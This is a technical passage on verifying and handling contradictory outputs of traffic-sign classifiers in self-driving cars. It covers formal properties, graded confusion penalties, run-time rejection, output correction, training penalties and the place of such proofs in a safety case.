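With 43 labels, requiring both incompatible labels to score at least as high as every other label adds 82 inequalities. Because the sigmoid preserves order, each one can be written in the property file as a linear comparison of logits, such as `(assert (>= Y_12 Y_0))`. The inequalities are redundant for softmax thresholds above 1/3, since two labels above 1/3 leave less than 1/3 for all the others. Fewer images satisfy the query with these inequalities, so its counterexamples are more relevant, but a proof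 that none exist rules out less.

Whether to add the condition depends on how the car uses the scores. If one part of the program brakes whenever "stop" reaches 0.6 and another drives on whenever "priority road" reaches 0.6, a high score for "yield" doesn't prevent the conflict, and the condition would hide a real fault. If the car acts only on the top label, the query includes harmless cases even with the condition, such as a stop sign that scores 0.99 on "stop" and 0.7 on "priority road". An engineer worried about the top label switching between the two could also require their logits to be within a small margin of each other.

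### How serious a confusion is

The two-label property treats one pair as unacceptable and ignores every other confusion. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, use a graded alternative. Their example is a self-driving car whose vision system may mistake a dog for a cat but must not mistake a tree for another car. The engineer chooses a distance d(i, j) between every two labels, with d(i, i) = 0. For a picture x with correct label i, the average distance of the network's answer must stay within a limit ε:

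d(i, 0) · P(0|x) + d(i, 1) · P(1|x) + … + d(i, 42) · P(42|x) ≤ ε,

where P(j|x) is the softmax value of label j (the sum here runs over the 43 road signs).

The stop-sign picture with logits 3.0, 2.0 and 0.0 for "stop", "priority road" and "yield" illustrates the calculation. Suppose that the distance from "stop" is 1 for "priority road", 0.2 for "yield" and 0.5 for each of the other labels. The average distance is then

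1 · 0.253 + 0.2 · 0.034 + 0.5 · 0.025 = 0.27.

If "yield" had the second-highest score and "priority road" the third, the average would be 0.10. A limit of 0.2 separates the two cases, although the classifier's confidence in "stop" is the same in both.

To verify the condition, Qin and colleagues multiply it by the softmax denominator, which turns it into a weighted sum of exponentials:

(d(i, 0) − ε) · exp(z_0) + … + (d(i, 42) − ε) · exp(z_42) ≤ 0.

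The method then bounds each exponential from above by the straight line joining its values at the two ends of that logit's range. The resulting optimization problem is convex and therefore tractable, but the bound it gives can be too loose, so failing to find a proof doesn't mean the network breaks the limit.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with distances from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The limit of 0.23 allowed confusion among vehicles or among animals. When pixel values could change by up to 6 on a scale of 255, fewer than 0.9 per cent of test images remained undecided, with neither proof nor counterexample. Of two networks with similar test accuracy, one had a proof for 93.5 per cent of the test images and the other for 84.3 per cent. On pictures blended from an aeroplane, a ship and a truck, the network with more proofs also gave vehicle labels more consistently.

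The graded property detects the swapped network, because a stop sign with a softmax value of 0.98 for "priority road" has an average distance of at least 0.98. It can also rule out the two-label fault. If "priority road" has a softmax value of at least τ on a picture of a stop sign, the average distance is at least τ times the distance between the two signs. With that distance set to 1, a proof for ε = 0.23 near a photograph of a stop sign excludes every contradiction at τ = 0.4 there. But the method needs a labelled photograph to start from, and its guarantee covers only small changes to that photograph. The two-label check can cover pictures far from any photograph, though it guarantees less about each one.

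### Rejecting contradictions or ruling them out

A car's program can also check for contradictions while the car is driving. It compares both scores with the threshold and rejects the answer if both are high. This takes two comparisons per picture and no verifier, and it works on every picture, including those outside the input set of any proof. With this check, the whole system satisfies the property whatever classifier it uses, just as every softmax network satisfies it when the threshold is above 0.5.

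*Machine Learning with Requirements*, a 2023 manifesto that builds on ROAD-R, points out that the system controlling the vehicle has to handle contradictory predictions specially, but it gives no general recipe for doing so. A car that stops at every contradiction may be hit from behind when it brakes without reason on a priority road. Handing over to a human driver may take too long at a junction. A proof before deployment is useful because it shows that the car never needs such a fallback for inputs in the set the proof covers.

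If the verifier has proved the property but the run-time check finds a contradiction, either the picture lies outside the input set or the deployed program doesn't match the verified network. Both possibilities are worth investigating. If the verifier ran out of time, the run-time check covers the pictures that a proof would have covered.

Output rules make contradictions impossible. The invented example below shows several ways to handle a stop sign that the classifier gets wrong. The threshold is 0.6, and the other 41 logits are too low to affect the softmax values.

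| Treatment | "Priority road" | "Stop" | What the car receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (sigmoid values) | 0.80 | 0.70 | Both signs |
| Lower the smaller score to just below the threshold | 0.80 | 0.599 | "Priority road" |
| Compute softmax from the same logits | 0.63 | 0.37 | "Priority road" |
| Reject at run time | 0.80 | 0.70 | No answer, so the fallback applies |

Two of these treatments remove the contradiction but not the error. They also remove the only indication that something was wrong, because "priority road" now looks like an ordinary answer. Rejection keeps the warning but doesn't identify the road sign. If the classifier had scored the two labels 0.80 and 0.10, none of the treatments would have changed anything.

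Giunchiglia and colleagues tested this on real predictions in ROAD-R. They corrected each prediction with a solver that finds the set of label switches with the lowest total penalty that makes all 243 requirements hold. This took about a millisecond at most. When every switch had the same penalty, detection became slightly less accurate for all six models. They then raised the penalty for switching labels that a model usually gets right. In one version, the penalty for removing a label is its average precision (a measure of how reliably the model detects that label) multiplied by its score. If "stop" had an average precision of 0.9 and "priority road" 0.6, the penalties in the example above would be 0.9 · 0.70 = 0.63 for removing "stop" and 0.6 · 0.80 = 0.48 for removing "priority road". The solver would remove "priority road", leaving the car with the correct label, "stop".

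A correction can repair an error if it uses information about which label is more reliable. More than 90 per cent of predictions contained violations, and these weighted corrections removed them all. But detection accuracy rose by at most 0.18 points on a scale of 100, so consistency and correctness were only very weakly related in these models.

Engineers can also discourage contradictions during training. Giunchiglia and colleagues added a penalty for each broken requirement and tried three ways of measuring how badly a prediction breaks it. For two incompatible labels with scores a and b, the penalties are a · b, the smaller of a and b, and a + b − 1 (or zero if that is negative). The maximum of the second quantity is the critical threshold. The penalties often improved detection but never significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a requirement. The best model, RCGRU,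 rose from 30.78 points to 31.78 with a penalty alone and to 31.81 with both a penalty and corrected outputs.

Zeno and colleagues also penalized the product of the two scores, and their penalty did reduce contradictions, from 46 to 4 per cent. It also cost seven points of recall, and their analysis explains how this can happen. For scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty pushes the logit of the lower label down four times as hard as that of the higher one, since

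0.8 · 0.2 · (1 − 0.2) = 0.128 and 0.2 · 0.8 · (1 − 0.8) = 0.032.

The penalty doesn't use the correct label, so if the wrong label has the higher score, the penalty strengthens the error. The researchers switched it on only after two passes through the data, hoping the right labels would score higher by then, but that was apparently too early. The penalty also doesn't guarantee that the network will avoid contradictions on new pictures, so a network trained this way still needs a verifier or a run-time check.

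*Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification* (Buleshnyi, Polova and colleagues, 2025) proposes a second network that takes the separate scores of all labels and estimates how likely each combination is. For example, if separate classifiers rate a song 60 per cent likely to be angry and aggressive and 55 per cent likely to be folk, the second network can give a low probability to the song being both. The search for the most likely combination may still return one that breaks a rule, so the researchers also developed a version that enforces the rules.

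Comparing several classifiers is a stricter form of run-time rejection. In *Meet MASKS* (Hoseinpour Dehkordi, Alizadeh and Movaghar, 2020), each classifier receives the picture and many altered versions of it, and lists every label it gives to any of them. The system accepts an answer only if exactly one label appears on all the lists. If one classifier lists "stop" and "priority road" and another lists "stop" and "yield", the answer is "stop". Hoseinpour Dehkordi and colleagues report that, on images of digits, clothing and fruit, the system made about a tenth as many errors as the individual classifiers. Unlike a check on one network, this method can resolve a contradiction. It can fail if the classifiers share a mistake, because the wrong label may then be the only one on every list.

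### The place in a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and one proof about two labels can support only a small part of it. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018), an open-source toolbox for neural networks in automated driving, includes a diagram that shows where such a proof belongs. The diagram uses Goal Structuring Notation, which breaks a main goal into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. The main goal is that the network functions correctly, assuming the hardware and software have no faults. The argument covers the network's data preparation, training, testing and operation.

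The diagram shows several kinds of evidence about a sign classifier. The examples in the last column are illustrations, not results from the paper.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The data cover all operating conditions | Coverage measures | No pictures of stop signs in snow |
| The network performs well in tests | Accuracy and similar measures | Stop signs classified as "priority road" |
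| It tolerates known disturbances | Loss of confidence under noise, haze or snow | A sign that the network misses in bad weather |
| It behaves correctly with respect to a specification | Formal verification | A picture that scores high on both signs |
| It raises warnings in operation | A monitor that compares neuron patterns with those from training | A picture unlike any in the training data |

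The two-label proof belongs in the fourth row, which the diagram labels with the assumption that engineers can specify the relevant knowledge formally. This is doubtful for most knowledge about road signs, but "no sign is both a stop sign and a priority road sign" is easy to specify. In the toolbox's own similar example, a network selects which vehicle to follow from up to ten boxes. If the camera has found only eight vehicles, the network must never select box 9 or 10. This check also doesn't require knowing the correct choice, because an empty box is always wrong.

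The other rows cover errors that the proof misses. In a test on German traffic signs, Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg added random noise to a picture of the sign that ends a no-overtaking zone. The network's confidence in the correct label fell from 100 to 16.6 per cent, and its answer changed. A network can make this error without ever scoring two labels high. The coverage measures address an earlier problem, which is whether the pictures include enough combinations of conditions. Five attributes, such as weather, time of day and road surface, give 72 combinations and 57 pairs of conditions from different attributes. Six photographs from a motorway near Munich covered 32 of those pairs, and the tool suggested a cloudy night on a dry right-hand bend as the most useful next picture. The monitor in the last row can warn about an unfamiliar picture even if only one label scores high.

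The claim in the safety case should be no broader than the proof. A supportable claim would be "for every picture in the stated input set, the sigmoid values of labels 12 and 14 are never both 0.6 or more". The proof does not support the broader claim that the classifier does not confuse stop and priority road signs, since the swapped network confuses them every time. The safety case should also list the assumptions behind the claim, including that the two labels exclude each other, that the input set contains the pictures the car will encounter, and that the deployed program stays within the allowed rounding margin of the verified network. Each assumption needs its own evidence, and the one about the input set is usually the hardest to support.

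A timeout adds no evidence to the fourth row. A counterexample refutes the claim as written, so the engineer has to either retrain the network or narrow the input set and justify the change. A run-time check supports the part of the argument about operation, but only if there is separate evidence that the fallback is safe.
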